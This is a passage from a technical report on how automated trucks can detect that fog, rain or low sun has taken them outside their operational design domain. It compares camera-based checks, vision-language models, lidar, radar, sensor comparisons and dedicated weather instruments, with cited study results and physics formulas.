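Ferreira and colleagues, by contrast, found that the result depended on the images. Their third check, which used reconstruction, scored 0.47 on everyday images in intense fog but −0.28 on traffic signs, which is worse than guessing. A negative score means that the check raised alarms at a higher rate on clear images than on foggy ones. The loss of detail in fog would produce this result, though the researchers did not test that explanation. In heavy snow the pattern reversed, with −0.01 on everyday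 images and 0.81 on signs. Snowflakes add detail, which could account for the good score on signs, but it is unclear why the everyday images showed no effect. A supplier who has tested a reconstruction check on one road type in one kind of weather therefore has little basis for claiming that it works on other roads or in other weather.

One remedy is to treat an unusually low error as a warning too. This should catch some easily redrawn fog, but it would also cause false alarms on plain scenes, such as an empty road beside a concrete wall.

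The autoencoder behind the perfect result from 2019 separated city scenes from motorway scenes just as completely, although the city images had no fog. It measures how unfamiliar an image is, whatever the cause. A truck whose route ends on city streets would set off the alarm on arrival, unless the developers had included those streets in the training images.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image with written instructions and answers in text. An engineer can give it a list of ODD conditions, ask which of them the image shows, and change the list without retraining the model. Its developers have usually trained it separately from the truck's perception system, on a much wider range of images. It therefore shares less software with that system than the other designs do, but it still relies on images taken through the same windscreen.

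In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on 232 concepts with 10 images each. Twelve of the concepts were weather conditions, and another 42 were "trigger conditions", such as a sign that is hard to read. The researchers measured recall, the share of images for which the model named the right concept.

| Model | All concepts | Weather | Trigger conditions |
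|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Even the best model missed nearly a quarter of the weather images. Its lead over GPT-4o is about six images, too few to rank the two.

A truck's camera would capture harder images than these. The team chose each image by hand to show its concept unambiguously, mostly in daylight, whereas a domain check has to assess mist near the ODD limit, at dusk, through a wet windscreen. The weather prompt distinguishes graupel, sleet and hail, and a model that confuses them scores a miss even if the ODD excludes all three, so the scoring was stricter than necessary on this point. Each image carried only its main label, so the researchers could not measure how often the models named weather that wasn't there.

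GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the instructions. It was 0.40 when the model received all the concepts in a single list, and 0.73 when the researchers split the task among five expert roles, one of them for weather, and asked each to reason step by step. The five-role version submitted each image five times and used about 24,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) per image. Recall was lower, at 0.68, when the model identified the signs, then the road markings, the scenery, the weather and finally the trigger conditions, with each step building on the last. This order would be especially bad in fog, because distant signs fade early and the weather step would start from an incomplete description of the scene.

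The prompts also reward correct answers and penalise wrong ones, to discourage guessing. This may suit a general survey of road images, but it encourages a model to omit fog when the image is unclear. A domain check needs to penalise missed conditions more heavily than false reports. The weather prompt partly addresses this by letting the model name two conditions when it is uncertain.

Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a standalone sensor in the vehicle. They recommend the models for work such as auditing a route in advance, where people can correct the mistakes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but a lower average miss rate would not show whether the remaining misses fall on the images where perception also fails.

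### Whether separate training makes networks independent

A supplier who gives the check its own network might argue that separate training makes it independent of perception. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested how independent separate training makes two networks. They trained some pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and others to sort small colour photographs of animals and machines. The two networks in a pair could differ in training data, architecture and initialisation (the method of setting the starting weights). The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times and calculated the correlation between the two networks' errors.

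| What differed between the two networks | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture and initialisation | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Only the training data made much difference, and using different data also reduced average accuracy. The letter networks that differed in all three respects were each wrong on about 10.4% of the images. Their errors had a correlation of 0.58, so both networks were wrong on about 6.5% of the images, compared with 1.1% if their errors had been independent.

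The researchers then sorted the images into eight groups by how undecided the two networks were. For pairs that differed in all three respects, the correlation in the most undecided group was 0.27 for letters and 0.23 for photographs. In the most confident group it was at least 0.99. There were probably few errors in that group, but when one network made a confident mistake, the other almost always did too. This weakens checks that compare several networks and treat agreement as a sign of certainty.

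Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to remove the dependence during training by penalising each network for repeating the other's mistakes. A strong penalty brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty left the correlation at around 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Different views of the same object helped more. To imitate different sensors, the researchers showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit from five angles. The mean correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that saw identical images of letters. The two tests used different datasets, so the angles may not explain the whole gap. Even so, all five networks were wrong together on about 3% of the digits, compared with the 0.1% or so that would be expected from their separate error rates if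 their errors were independent.

These networks classified tiny images, at most 32 pixels wide in the letter and photograph tests, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Both networks in a pair also performed the same task, whereas a domain check and an object detector perform different ones. The figure of about 0.6 therefore should not be used as an estimate for the truck. But the networks were this strongly correlated even without fog in front of a shared lens, so a supplier who relies on separate training needs measurements to support the claim.

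### The case for sharing the camera

A check that reads the driving camera has the advantage of using the same images as perception. If grease covers the windscreen in front of the lens, or the exposure is too short for a dark road, the evidence is in those images. An accurate visibility meter elsewhere on the truck would miss both problems.

The truck's visibility limit of 200 metres is also only a stand-in for what matters, the distance at which perception finds a stationary car. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, make this point about speed limits in bad weather, most of which depend on how far people can see. They propose using the sensor's own detection distance. Their method, which they applied to lidar in rain, finds the speed at which the stopping distance equals the detection distance, and allows for reduced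 friction on a wet road. For the hypothetical truck, with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the condition for a detection distance of 40 metres is

$$0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5} = 40,$$

which gives $v = 17.7$ m/s, or about 64 km/h. A check that could measure those 40 metres directly would allow the truck to slow down by the right amount, whether fog, dirt or glare had caused the loss.

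The check and perception can share a camera without failing together, as long as degradation makes the check more likely to report "outside". In the landing study, the detector made more errors as the fog thickened, while the image-statistics check missed fewer foggy images. Averaged over the three levels of fog, the detector was wrong on 26.5% of the images and the check accepted 28.9%. Both failed on 7.6% of the images, close to the 7.7% expected if their failures were independent. The fog was artificial and the three levels had equal weight, so this is weak evidence about real roads.

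It is harder to tell from the image how much perception has degraded. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tried to predict the errors of an object detector on real driving images. Their checks used measures of brightness, contrast, clearness and blur, as well as human labels for the weather, scene and time of day, which in effect gave them a near-perfect weather classifier. A check that raised alarms at random achieved a safety gain of 0.202, while the best of the four trained checks achieved 0.193. The safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every check, but in the published results they don't, so small differences mean little.

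The test also covered only images inside an ODD that Salvi and colleagues had derived from the data, and that ODD excludes rain and fog. The result therefore shows that weather labels and whole-image statistics are poor guides to individual errors in permitted weather, not that such checks fail in fog. When the researchers sorted the training images into groups, the detector was unreliable in one group of overcast daytime city scenes and reliable in a group of snowy ones. On the narrower task of predicting when the detector would miss a stopped car ahead, a neural network beat the random check, with a safety gain of 0.0048 against 0.0015. But its availability cost was 0.77, so it rejected most of the images that were safe to use.

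A camera check can measure the loss only if the loss leaves a trace in the image. Saturated pixels, smears and a black frame are easy to recognise. A car that has faded completely into grey fog leaves no trace, so no software can distinguish it from an empty road using that image alone. The software may still be able to recognise the fog from something else in view. On a truck that relies on another instrument to detect fog, a camera check is therefore worth having for dirt, drops and saturation, which that instrument may not detect.

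## Adding lidar and radar

A sensor that uses another signal may detect a stationary car that fog hides from a camera. Many automated vehicles combine cameras with lidar, which uses laser light, and radar, which uses radio waves, though Tesla dropped radar. How much a second modality (a kind of sensor, defined by its signal) would help the truck depends on the weather and on whether the sensor helps it to drive or to recognise that it has left its ODD.

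### Laser light in fog

A lidar sends out a pulse and times the echo, so its light crosses the fog twice. In fog with extinction coefficient $s$, a surface at distance $d$ that reflects a fraction $\rho$ of the light returns an echo proportional to

$$\rho\,\frac{e^{-2sd}}{d^2}.$$

Fog weakens lidar light as much as it weakens headlamp light at night, so if the optical range is 100 metres, 5% of the light remains after travelling to a car 50 metres away and back. In the truck's fog bank, where the optical range is 80 metres, only 1.1% remains after travelling to a car at the stopping distance of 60 metres and back, whereas the camera's image of that car keeps 11% of its contrast.

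These figures are based on the assumption that fog removes laser light at the same rate as visible light. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) cites a laboratory study that supports this. The study found no difference in loss between wavelengths of 600 and 1,500 nanometres when visibility was below 500 metres. The lidars tested in the paper work at 905 nanometres.

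The formula also predicts a lidar's range. Two of the tested lidars have a range of 120 metres for a surface that reflects 80% of the light and 50 metres for one that reflects 10%. In the truck's fog bank, they would get an equally strong echo from these surfaces only up to 34 and 22 metres away. Doubling the laser's power would extend the longer range from 120 to 170 metres in clear air, but only from 34 to 39 metres in the fog.

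Bijelic and colleagues measured the loss in a French climate chamber that holds fog at a chosen density. A person moved a half-metre target that reflected 90% of the light along the line of sight to find how far away each of four lidars could detect it. At visibilities below 40 metres, that distance was well under 25 metres. The formula gives about 23 metres at a visibility of 40 metres. The researchers regard their ranges as an upper bound because the fog had wetted the target and the target always faced the sensors. With a range of 25 metres, the truck could stop in time only at speeds up to about 49 km/h.

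Those lidars are now old, and current ones may detect objects much farther away in clear air, but their light still has to travel through the fog to the object and back.

In the chamber, fog droplets near the sensors also returned enough light to surround them with a cloud of false points. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) simulated the effect on a network that detects objects in lidar data. As the fog thickened, the network's detection range fell, and in the densest fog it also reported nonexistent vehicles and pedestrians close to the car. The simulated fog thus caused both missed and false detections, which weakens Mobileye's argument about fog.

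### Radio waves in fog and rain

Automotive radars commonly work at 77 GHz, where the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres. Fog droplets are generally smaller than a tenth of a millimetre, too small to disturb such a wave much. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, publishes formulas for the loss. ITU's *Attenuation due to clouds and fog* (2023) gives the loss per kilometre as

$$\gamma = K\,w,$$

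where $w$ is the mass of liquid water in a cubic metre of air and $K$ depends on frequency and temperature. At 77 GHz and 10°C, $K$ works out at about 3.15 decibels per kilometre for each gram per cubic metre. Thick fog, with a visibility of about 50 metres, typically holds half a gram. The loss is then 1.6 decibels per kilometre, or 0.16 decibels over the 100 metres to a car 50 metres away and back, so 96% of the signal survives. Fog with an optical range of 100 metres normally holds less water and removes even less of the radar signal, though it removes 95% of the lidar's.

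Rain is harder on radar because raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength. ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005) uses

$$\gamma_R = k R^{\alpha},$$

where $R$ is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. At 77 GHz, for horizontally polarised waves, $k$ is 1.132 and $\alpha$ is 0.718. In very heavy rain of 50 mm/h the loss is 18.8 decibels per kilometre, and about 65% of the signal survives the same 100 metres. At the truck's ODD limit of 10 mm/h, 87% survives.

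A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance even in clear air, so these losses reduce the radar's range by a smaller percentage than they reduce the echo's strength. A radar that detects a car at 200 metres in clear air would detect it at about 193 metres in the thick fog and 146 metres in the very heavy rain. The formulas cover only the loss in the air. Raindrops also send back their own echoes, and a film of water or slush on the radar's cover can weaken the signal further.

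Radar's weakness is its coarse resolution. The radar used in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) had an angular resolution of one degree, which is about a metre at the truck's stopping distance. A pedestrian standing beside a parked car could merge with the car in the radar data.

They also point out that low sun affects lidar and radar less than cameras. Both supply their own illumination, and their receivers accept only a narrow band of frequencies. The pairs that fail together therefore change with the weather:

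| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Sensors that share the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses contrast | Loses range and sees false points nearby | Loses a few per cent of its signal | Camera and lidar |
| Very heavy rain | Streaks in the air, drops on the glass | Loses range and sees false points | Loses about a third of its signal at 50 m | All three, radar probably least |
| Low sun in clear air | Saturation and scattered light | Little effect | Almost no effect | None |
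| Low sun in fog | Both effects together | Same loss as in ordinary fog | Same small loss as in ordinary fog | Camera and lidar |

Lidar is a sensible addition for a truck that has trouble only with low sun. In the earlier calculation, however, low sun in fog caused almost all the joint failures of perception and the camera check, and the lidar would also lose most of its range in those conditions.

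### Tests on the road

Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019 in a car fitted with cameras, lidar and radar. They labelled about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 4,000 in snow or rain, and 1,000 each in light fog and dense fog (visibility below 100 metres). In related fog-chamber recordings at 23 metres' visibility, the camera and lidar both deteriorated badly while the radar kept working. The team also noticed that extreme weather was local and changed quickly, which is a problem for a domain check that averages its readings over several seconds.

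By one estimate, thick fog occurs during only 0.01% of typical driving in North America, so a test fleet would need about 10,000 hours of ordinary driving to collect one hour of it.

Older automotive radars measured distance, horizontal angle and relative speed, while newer "4D" radars add the vertical angle. *K-Radar* (2022) provides 35,000 frames from such a radar, with lidar and camera recordings of the same scenes and labels for 93,300 objects up to 120 metres away. According to *Enhanced K-Radar* (2023), the data include fog, rain and snow. Object detectors using only the radar data remained robust in bad weather and benefited from height information. Height should also help to distinguish a stationary car from a bridge over the road, which is difficult with ordinary radar.

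*Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) goes beyond detecting vehicles and derives short scene descriptions from 4D radar. Its K-Radar tests include weather that was absent from the training data, which makes them appropriate for a system that may leave its ODD. But robust radar performance is evidence about driving in fog, and checking whether the system is still within its ODD requires different evidence.

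### Seeing through fog and noticing it

Suppose the truck's makers add a radar to task perception and leave the camera-based domain check unchanged. In the earlier example, perception and the check both failed on 4% of drives outside the ODD. If the radar misses the dangerous object on 5% of those drives, the joint failure rate falls to 0.2%. A lidar that missed it on 70% of them would reduce the rate only to 2.8%. In both cases the check still misses 10.8% of exits. The radar makes a missed exit less dangerous, provided the truck brakes for objects that only the radar detects.

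Radar is good for driving in fog because its data look nearly the same there as in clear air, but this also means software cannot use the data to tell whether the truck is in fog. A domain check that used only radar would share almost no physical causes of failure with the camera, but it would report that the truck was inside its operational design domain in every fog bank.

Radar can reveal fog indirectly by detecting an object that the camera should also detect but does not. If the camera detects vehicles up to 120 metres away in clear air but only 40 metres away in a fog bank, the check needs a vehicle between those two distances. If the vehicles ahead are randomly spaced and 500 metres apart on average, that 80-metre stretch contains at least one vehicle about 15% of the time. The check misses the fog the other 85% of the time because there is no vehicle in that stretch for the radar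 to detect.

This check is a poor weather instrument but much better protection against joint failure, because most of its misses happen when there is nothing ahead to hit. With a stationary car ahead, the disagreement begins at 120 metres. If the check takes a second to confirm it, the truck travels 22 metres in that time and has 98 metres left to stop, of which it needs about 60.

This check can fail for two kinds of object. Many radar systems ignore stationary objects, because signs, barriers and bridges produce so many stationary echoes. On a truck with that filter, the radar would not report the stationary car. Other objects, such as pedestrians and wooden pallets, reflect radio waves weakly. The radar and the camera may both miss such an object, and the check then detects no disagreement.

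Lidar is in almost the opposite position. It loses range in fog, but the echoes from nearby droplets can report the fog even on an empty road. In uniform fog, the echo from droplets at distance $r$ is proportional to $e^{-2sr}/r^2$. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the echo strengths at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$s = \frac{1}{2(r_2-r_1)}\,\ln\frac{P_1r_1^2}{P_2r_2^2}.$$

With distances of 5 and 15 metres, a ratio of 1.82 inside the logarithm implies an optical range of 100 metres. This calculation needs no object, unlike the camera method, which relies on two lane markings. Thicker fog also produces stronger echoes close to the truck, so the lidar's evidence of fog does not weaken as the camera's does. Fog, the shared cause, degrades the lidar's view of the road but also makes the check more likely to return "outside", as designers want.

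The domain check needs the lidar's echoes from fog, which perception engineers usually want to remove. Bijelic and colleagues say these false points must be filtered out, and one of the lidars in the fog chamber had a modified lens and a tinted cover that reduced them. Such modifications make the sensor better for driving but less able to detect fog. The domain check should therefore read the lidar signal before it is filtered, much as Sokolsky and colleagues suggest reading a program's input before a library alters it.

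The check will still raise some false alarms, because exhaust, dust and spray also produce nearby echoes. Echoes from the first 15 metres show the fog around the truck but not the fog bank ahead, so the warning usually comes as perception is lost rather than before. If mud covers the lidar's window, no light returns from the droplets, and a poorly designed check would report clear air.

### Comparing what the sensors report

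A disagreement check can also compare camera and lidar directly. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) presents one built for a model car. Each sensor has its own network, which lists detected objects with their class, size, distance and confidence. The monitor calculates a safety zone from the car's speed, steering angle and braking ability, and checks whether the two lists agree inside that zone. Restricting the check to this zone usefully prevents alarms about objects that do not matter.

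Their safety requirement is that two different sensor sources consistently detect the objects inside the zone. But the monitor checks only the lists of detected objects. If fog hides the stationary car from both sensors, both lists are empty and therefore match, even though the system has violated the requirement.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) analyses such comparisons mathematically. It distinguishes detecting that something has failed from identifying what has failed. If one of two sensors is wrong, comparing them can reveal that there is a failure but not which sensor is at fault. If both are wrong in the same way, the comparison may not reveal a failure at all.

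With more sensors, engineers can use the pattern of agreements. Let $N$ be the number of things that can fail, and suppose each test compares two of them and is reliable unless both have failed. Borrowing a result from research on computers with many processors, Antonante and colleagues guarantee correct identification of up to $\kappa$ simultaneous faults, where

$$\kappa \le \frac{N-1}{2}.$$

Each item must also take part in at least $\kappa$ tests, and the tests must connect the items well enough. If each sensor channel counts as one item, two channels give $\kappa = 0$, three give $\kappa = 1$, and five are needed for $\kappa = 2$. A truck with camera, lidar and radar channels, and all three comparisons between them, can therefore identify one faulty channel, but in fog two may be faulty.

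This is what happens when only one vehicle could be ahead:

| What has happened | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar reports a car that does not exist | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Fog hides a real car from camera and lidar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Low sun hides a real car from the camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| All three miss a real car | Agree | Agree | Agree |

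The first two rows are identical. A program designed for at most one fault will identify the radar as faulty in both, and in fog this means discarding the only correct sensor. Adding more sensors of the same kind makes the problem worse. A truck with three cameras, a lidar and a radar has five channels and could in theory identify two faults, but fog may cause four.

However, the domain check does not always have to identify the faulty sensor. In the second row it still detects a disagreement, and if it treats every lasting disagreement as "outside", the truck stops. The truck will then also stop unnecessarily for each persistent radar ghost. If a manufacturer wants the truck to avoid those stops and keep driving on the sensors that seem healthy, the check must identify the faulty one.

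A designer could try to use probability to distinguish the first two rows. Suppose the truck encounters radar ghosts and real stationary cars in its lane equally often, each once per thousand kilometres. In clear air, camera and lidar both miss the real car once in 10,000 encounters, so an object that only the radar detects is almost certainly a ghost. If they both miss it half the time in fog, the chance that the object is real rises to one in three. That is too high to ignore, but the truck can use the higher figure only if it has detected the fog, which the domain check was supposed to do.

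Antonante and colleagues also offer probabilistic models, which need care for the same reason. In their main one, Noisy-OR, each fault has its own chance of making a test fail. If a camera fault and a lidar fault would each do so with probability 0.9, the test passes only 1% of the time under the model when both are present. This may be reasonable when the two sensors make different mistakes, but when both miss the same car, a test that compares them passes nearly every time. The framework allows other probability models, and engineers should measure the two-fault case separately for sensors whose faults can share a cause.

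The paper limits how far the average number of mistakes in identifying faults on the road can exceed the average in a test. With ten possible faults, 10,000 independent samples and 95% confidence, the difference is at most about 0.14 mistakes per sample, provided the samples represent the driving to come. At the North American rate for thick fog, about one of the 10,000 samples would include it, so the bound provides practically no assurance about fault identification in thick fog. Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator, where the monitors typically ran in under five milliseconds. Computing time is therefore a weak reason for leaving such comparisons out.

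### Voting and lidar-based monitors in fog

Some designs exclude the sensor or network that disagrees. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) run several different perception networks side by side, and a voter drops those whose results deviate strongly. They recognise that redundancy alone does not reveal which network is right. If the other networks depend on cameras and lidar, fog can make the radar-based network the outlier.

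A second monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the vehicle switches to a simpler method without machine learning, which groups lidar points into clusters and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. This fallback protects against gaps in the training data because it doesn't use any training data. It protects much less against fog, which shortens the range of its lidar too and surrounds the sensor with false points that could form clusters.

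A monitor from Intel can make the opposite error, treating a real object as false. The monitor, described in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021), divides the road into a grid and uses lidar points to estimate the probability that each cell contains an obstacle. It flags a missed object when perception reports nothing in a cell that is probably occupied, and a ghost when perception reports an object where the lidar found nothing. In fog, a real car that the radar has detected at 60 metres may return no usable lidar echo, so the monitor would flag it as a ghost. The paper leaves the response to other parts of the system, and one safe rule would be never to delete an object based on lidar alone when fog is possible.

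They also doubt that engineers can build channels that are both diverse enough and equally good, which matters because the weakest channel often determines how the vehicle behaves. A radar channel with such low resolution that it brakes for every sign would soon be the weakest. Better 4D radar may ease this problem more than a better method of voting among the channels.

### Why a fused network counts as one channel

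Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture of the road. It can make perception much better, but if one network receives all the data and produces one list of objects, the system has only one channel, or path to a decision. Even with three sensors, the domain check then has no second list to compare with the first.

The sensors may not compensate for each other. Most fusion networks learn from data recorded in clear weather, when an object that appears in one sensor's data usually appears in the others' too. Bijelic and colleagues found that the fusion methods of the time could perform worse than a single sensor when weather distorted some sensors' data more than others'.

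Their own network has a branch for each sensor. The branches exchange information, giving more weight to data with higher entropy (more varied values). A patch of grey fog has little variety, so the camera has less influence there. They trained the network on clear weather and tested it in fog, snow and rain. In the hard cases it beat earlier fusion methods by more than 8% in average precision, a standard score for object detectors. The result is from 2019, but weighting sensors by the current quality of their data still makes sense. However, false lidar points caused by fog might also add variety, so the network could give more weight to inaccurate data.

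For a domain check, the exchange between branches is a drawback because a distorted input can affect all of them. A more important problem is that the network receives a zero wherever a sensor returned no measurement, so open sky and fog that blocks the lidar's echo can look the same. A check on the fused output cannot recover the difference. Designers who want both good perception and a useful comparison can keep the fused network for driving and run a separate detector on each sensor for the check, though this requires more computing.

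Even separate detectors on separate sensors share some parts:

- **Windscreen and mounting.** A lidar behind the same glass as the camera looks through the same dirt and condensation. A radar in the bumper avoids these, but snow that the truck throws up can cover it and a roof lidar together.
- **Labels.** The problem of cars that annotators cannot see extends to radar if they work from camera images and lidar points. The radar network then learns to ignore echoes from cars that fog has hidden from both, and a test counts correct radar detections as ghosts. Training radar to match a vision network, as the phrase "vision-aligned" suggests, could carry the camera's errors into radar in a similar way.
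- **Computer.** The developers of the three-stack simulation described below found that a shortage of graphics processing power could drop a video frame and make the software miss objects. A crowded road could overload several detectors at once.
- **Clock and motion sensor.** The test car of Bijelic and colleagues synchronised all its sensors and corrected them for the car's movement with one motion unit. At 80 km/h, a common timing error of a tenth of a second puts every stationary object 2.2 metres out of place. The sensors still agree, so no comparison between them can find the error.

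Separate clocks would expose that last fault, but they would also drift apart and cause false disagreements. A shared clock with its own monitor seems better.

### Three driving stacks in one simulation

A driving stack is the complete software that perceives the road and plans a route along it. If stacks from different developers have different weaknesses, a vehicle could run several and compare their outputs. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* tested this idea with Baidu's Apollo, Autoware.Auto and comma.ai's openpilot. A script drove a simulated car through the same crossroads in ten scenarios with random traffic and one with a single car turning left. The researchers ran the stacks one after another and compared what each perceived with the simulator's record of the scene.

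They counted 42 errors:

| | Apollo | Autoware.Auto | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor used to detect objects | Lidar | Lidar | Camera |
| Missed objects | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Objects that did not exist | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Other errors | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Apollo, the most capable stack, made some errors that Autoware.Auto avoided. Apollo detected a fast cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto tracked the cyclist from the edge of the crossroads. In another run, Apollo overestimated the size of the vehicle ahead, while Autoware.Auto estimated it correctly. A less advanced stack can therefore correct a better one, which supports building channels differently.

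But the cyclist case is not evidence for mixing modalities. Both stacks detected objects by lidar in this set-up, so the difference probably lay in their software. None of the three systems used radar to detect objects. Openpilot's 17 misses are also weak evidence about cameras, because its developers designed it for highways and the test took place at an urban crossroads.

All the runs took place in good light and clear weather. Errors were totaled separately for each stack, so the counts cannot be used to work out how often two stacks missed the same object at the same moment. The researchers expect some weaknesses common to all channels to remain, and say there may be no channel capable of driving outside the ODD. Their proposed design compares the stacks' plans and perception of the road, gives each stack a safety score, and hands control to the one with the best score. In fog, two lidar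 stacks and a camera stack could all report the same empty road, and comparing them would then provide no grounds for lowering any stack's score.

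## Measuring weather with separate instruments

A weather instrument measures the air, the road surface or the windscreen, so it works without a car or pedestrian ahead, unlike a comparison between driving sensors.

### Signal diversity

A check is physically distinct from task perception only if it measures a different physical quantity and shares no relevant part with perception. Nuclear engineers call the use of different quantities signal diversity. Preckshot's 1994 guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, defines it as triggering protection from different measured quantities, any of which can reveal the danger even if the instruments misread the others. The guide ranks three arrangements from most to least diverse. The truck examples are not from the guide.

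| Arrangement | Reactor example | Truck example, alongside the driving camera |
|---|---|---|
| Different quantities, different physical effects | Pressure and neutron flux | A humidity sensor |
| Different quantities, same physical effect | Pressure and water level, both from differential pressure sensors | A meter that measures how much light the air scatters |
| Same quantity, another set of similar sensors | Four extra water level sensors | A second camera |

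The ranking measures how different two signals are, not how useful they are. The light-scattering meter ranks below the humidity sensor but is the better fog instrument, because it measures the quantity that the truck's ODD restricts.

Preckshot also describes a failure much like that of a camera in fog, in which the sensors that should respond to an event give abnormal readings, perhaps because the event has changed how they respond. Since engineers cannot predict all such failures, he recommends enough signal diversity to leave another way of detecting the event. But he warns that diversity cannot replace independence, and that analysts should assume diverse parts will fail together if they depend on each other. For example, a humidity sensor adds diversity, but it is not independent of the camera if it is wired to the camera's power supply.

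### How the instruments work

**Optical rain sensor.** A small lamp behind the windscreen sends infrared light into the glass at an angle, and a detector measures how much comes back from the outer surface. Light reflects completely if it meets that surface at more than the critical angle $\theta_c$, measured from the perpendicular, where

$$\sin\theta_c = \frac{n_{\text{outside}}}{n_{\text{glass}}}.$$

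The refractive index $n$ is about 1.5 for glass, 1.0 for air and 1.33 for water, so the critical angle is 42° where the glass is dry and 62° where a drop covers it. Light arriving at 45° therefore reflects completely from dry glass but mostly escapes through a drop. The sensor detects water on one patch of glass, which is enough to control an automatic wiper. Its reading is difficult to convert into millimetres of rain per hour because the amount of water on the glass also depends on the truck's speed, the wiper and spray from other vehicles.

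An **acoustic wetness sensor** uses a microphone or vibration sensor in the wheel arch to pick up the noise of water thrown against the arch by the tyre. The noise depends on the truck's speed as well as the depth of water, so the software has to correct for speed. The sensor can detect a wet road long after the rain has stopped, so it would suit an ODD limit on spray or wet roads.

A forward-scatter visibility meter shines a beam of light through a small volume of air, and a detector set at an angle to the beam collects some of the light that the droplets scatter. Fog absorbs very little light, so the signal is roughly proportional to the extinction coefficient. When the optical range falls from 200 to 80 metres, the signal rises by a factor of 2.5. Thicker fog also strengthens the lidar's echoes from nearby droplets.

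**Humidity and temperature sensors.** A common type of humidity sensor has a thin polymer film whose electrical capacitance changes as it absorbs water vapour. Combined with the temperature, this measurement shows how close the air is to saturation. Fog needs nearly saturated air, so a low reading is good evidence against it, but a high reading cannot show how thick any fog is. At 10°C, saturated air holds about 9.4 grams of vapour per cubic metre, and thick fog adds only about half a gram of liquid droplets. The relative humidity is close to 100% whether visibility is 80 metres or several kilometres. Cooling saturated air by less than 1°C is enough to condense that half gram, so a truck can drive from clear, damp air into fog by descending into a slightly colder valley.

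**Calculated sun position.** No light sensor is necessary to predict where the sun will be. Its elevation $h$ above the horizon follows from

$$\sin h = \sin\varphi\,\sin\delta + \cos\varphi\,\cos\delta\,\cos H,$$

where $\varphi$ is the latitude, $\delta$ is the sun's declination (its angle north or south of the equator, which depends on the date), and $H$ is its hour angle, which changes by 15° an hour and is zero at solar noon. A similar formula gives its compass direction. If the camera points horizontally and the sun is $\Delta$ degrees to the side of the truck's heading, the angle $\psi$ between the sun and the camera's line of sight satisfies

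$$\cos\psi = \cos h\,\cos\Delta.$$

With the sun 6° above the horizon and 8° to the side, $\psi$ is 10°, the minimum the truck's ODD allows. On a 3% uphill gradient, the camera points 1.7° higher and $\psi$ shrinks to about 9°, which puts the truck outside its ODD. The calculation therefore needs the gradient as well as the heading. A one-minute clock error shifts the sun's calculated position by at most a quarter of a degree.

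The prediction is available before the truck reaches a bend, and glare cannot corrupt it. Its main drawback is false alarms, because the formula does not account for clouds, buildings or trees. A developer could use the camera to cancel the alarm whenever the sky looks overcast, but then an error in the camera's reading of the sky could again make the check fail.

| Source | What it cannot detect | What could make it wrongly report "inside" |
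|---|---|---|
| Optical rain sensor | Fog that has not wetted the glass | The wiper has just cleared the patch |
| Acoustic wetness sensor | Fog, or the first rain on a dry road | The truck is moving too slowly to throw up water |
| Forward-scatter meter | Glare, or dirt in front of the camera | Dirt on the meter's own windows weakens the signal |
| Humidity and temperature sensors | Smoke and dust | The humidity reading has drifted downwards |
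| Calculated sun position | Reflections from wet roads or glass buildings | The heading or gradient is wrong |

### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's automated driving system, comes closest to a production example of measuring weather with separate instruments. In December 2021 it became the first system to meet the UN approval rules for Level 3, where the driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) lists heavy rain, snowstorms and heavy fog among the conditions that restrict the ODD. "Several dedicated sensors" detect them, and the car also monitors whether the weather is interfering with its driving sensors. If conditions become too bad, the car refuses to activate the system or asks the driver to take over.

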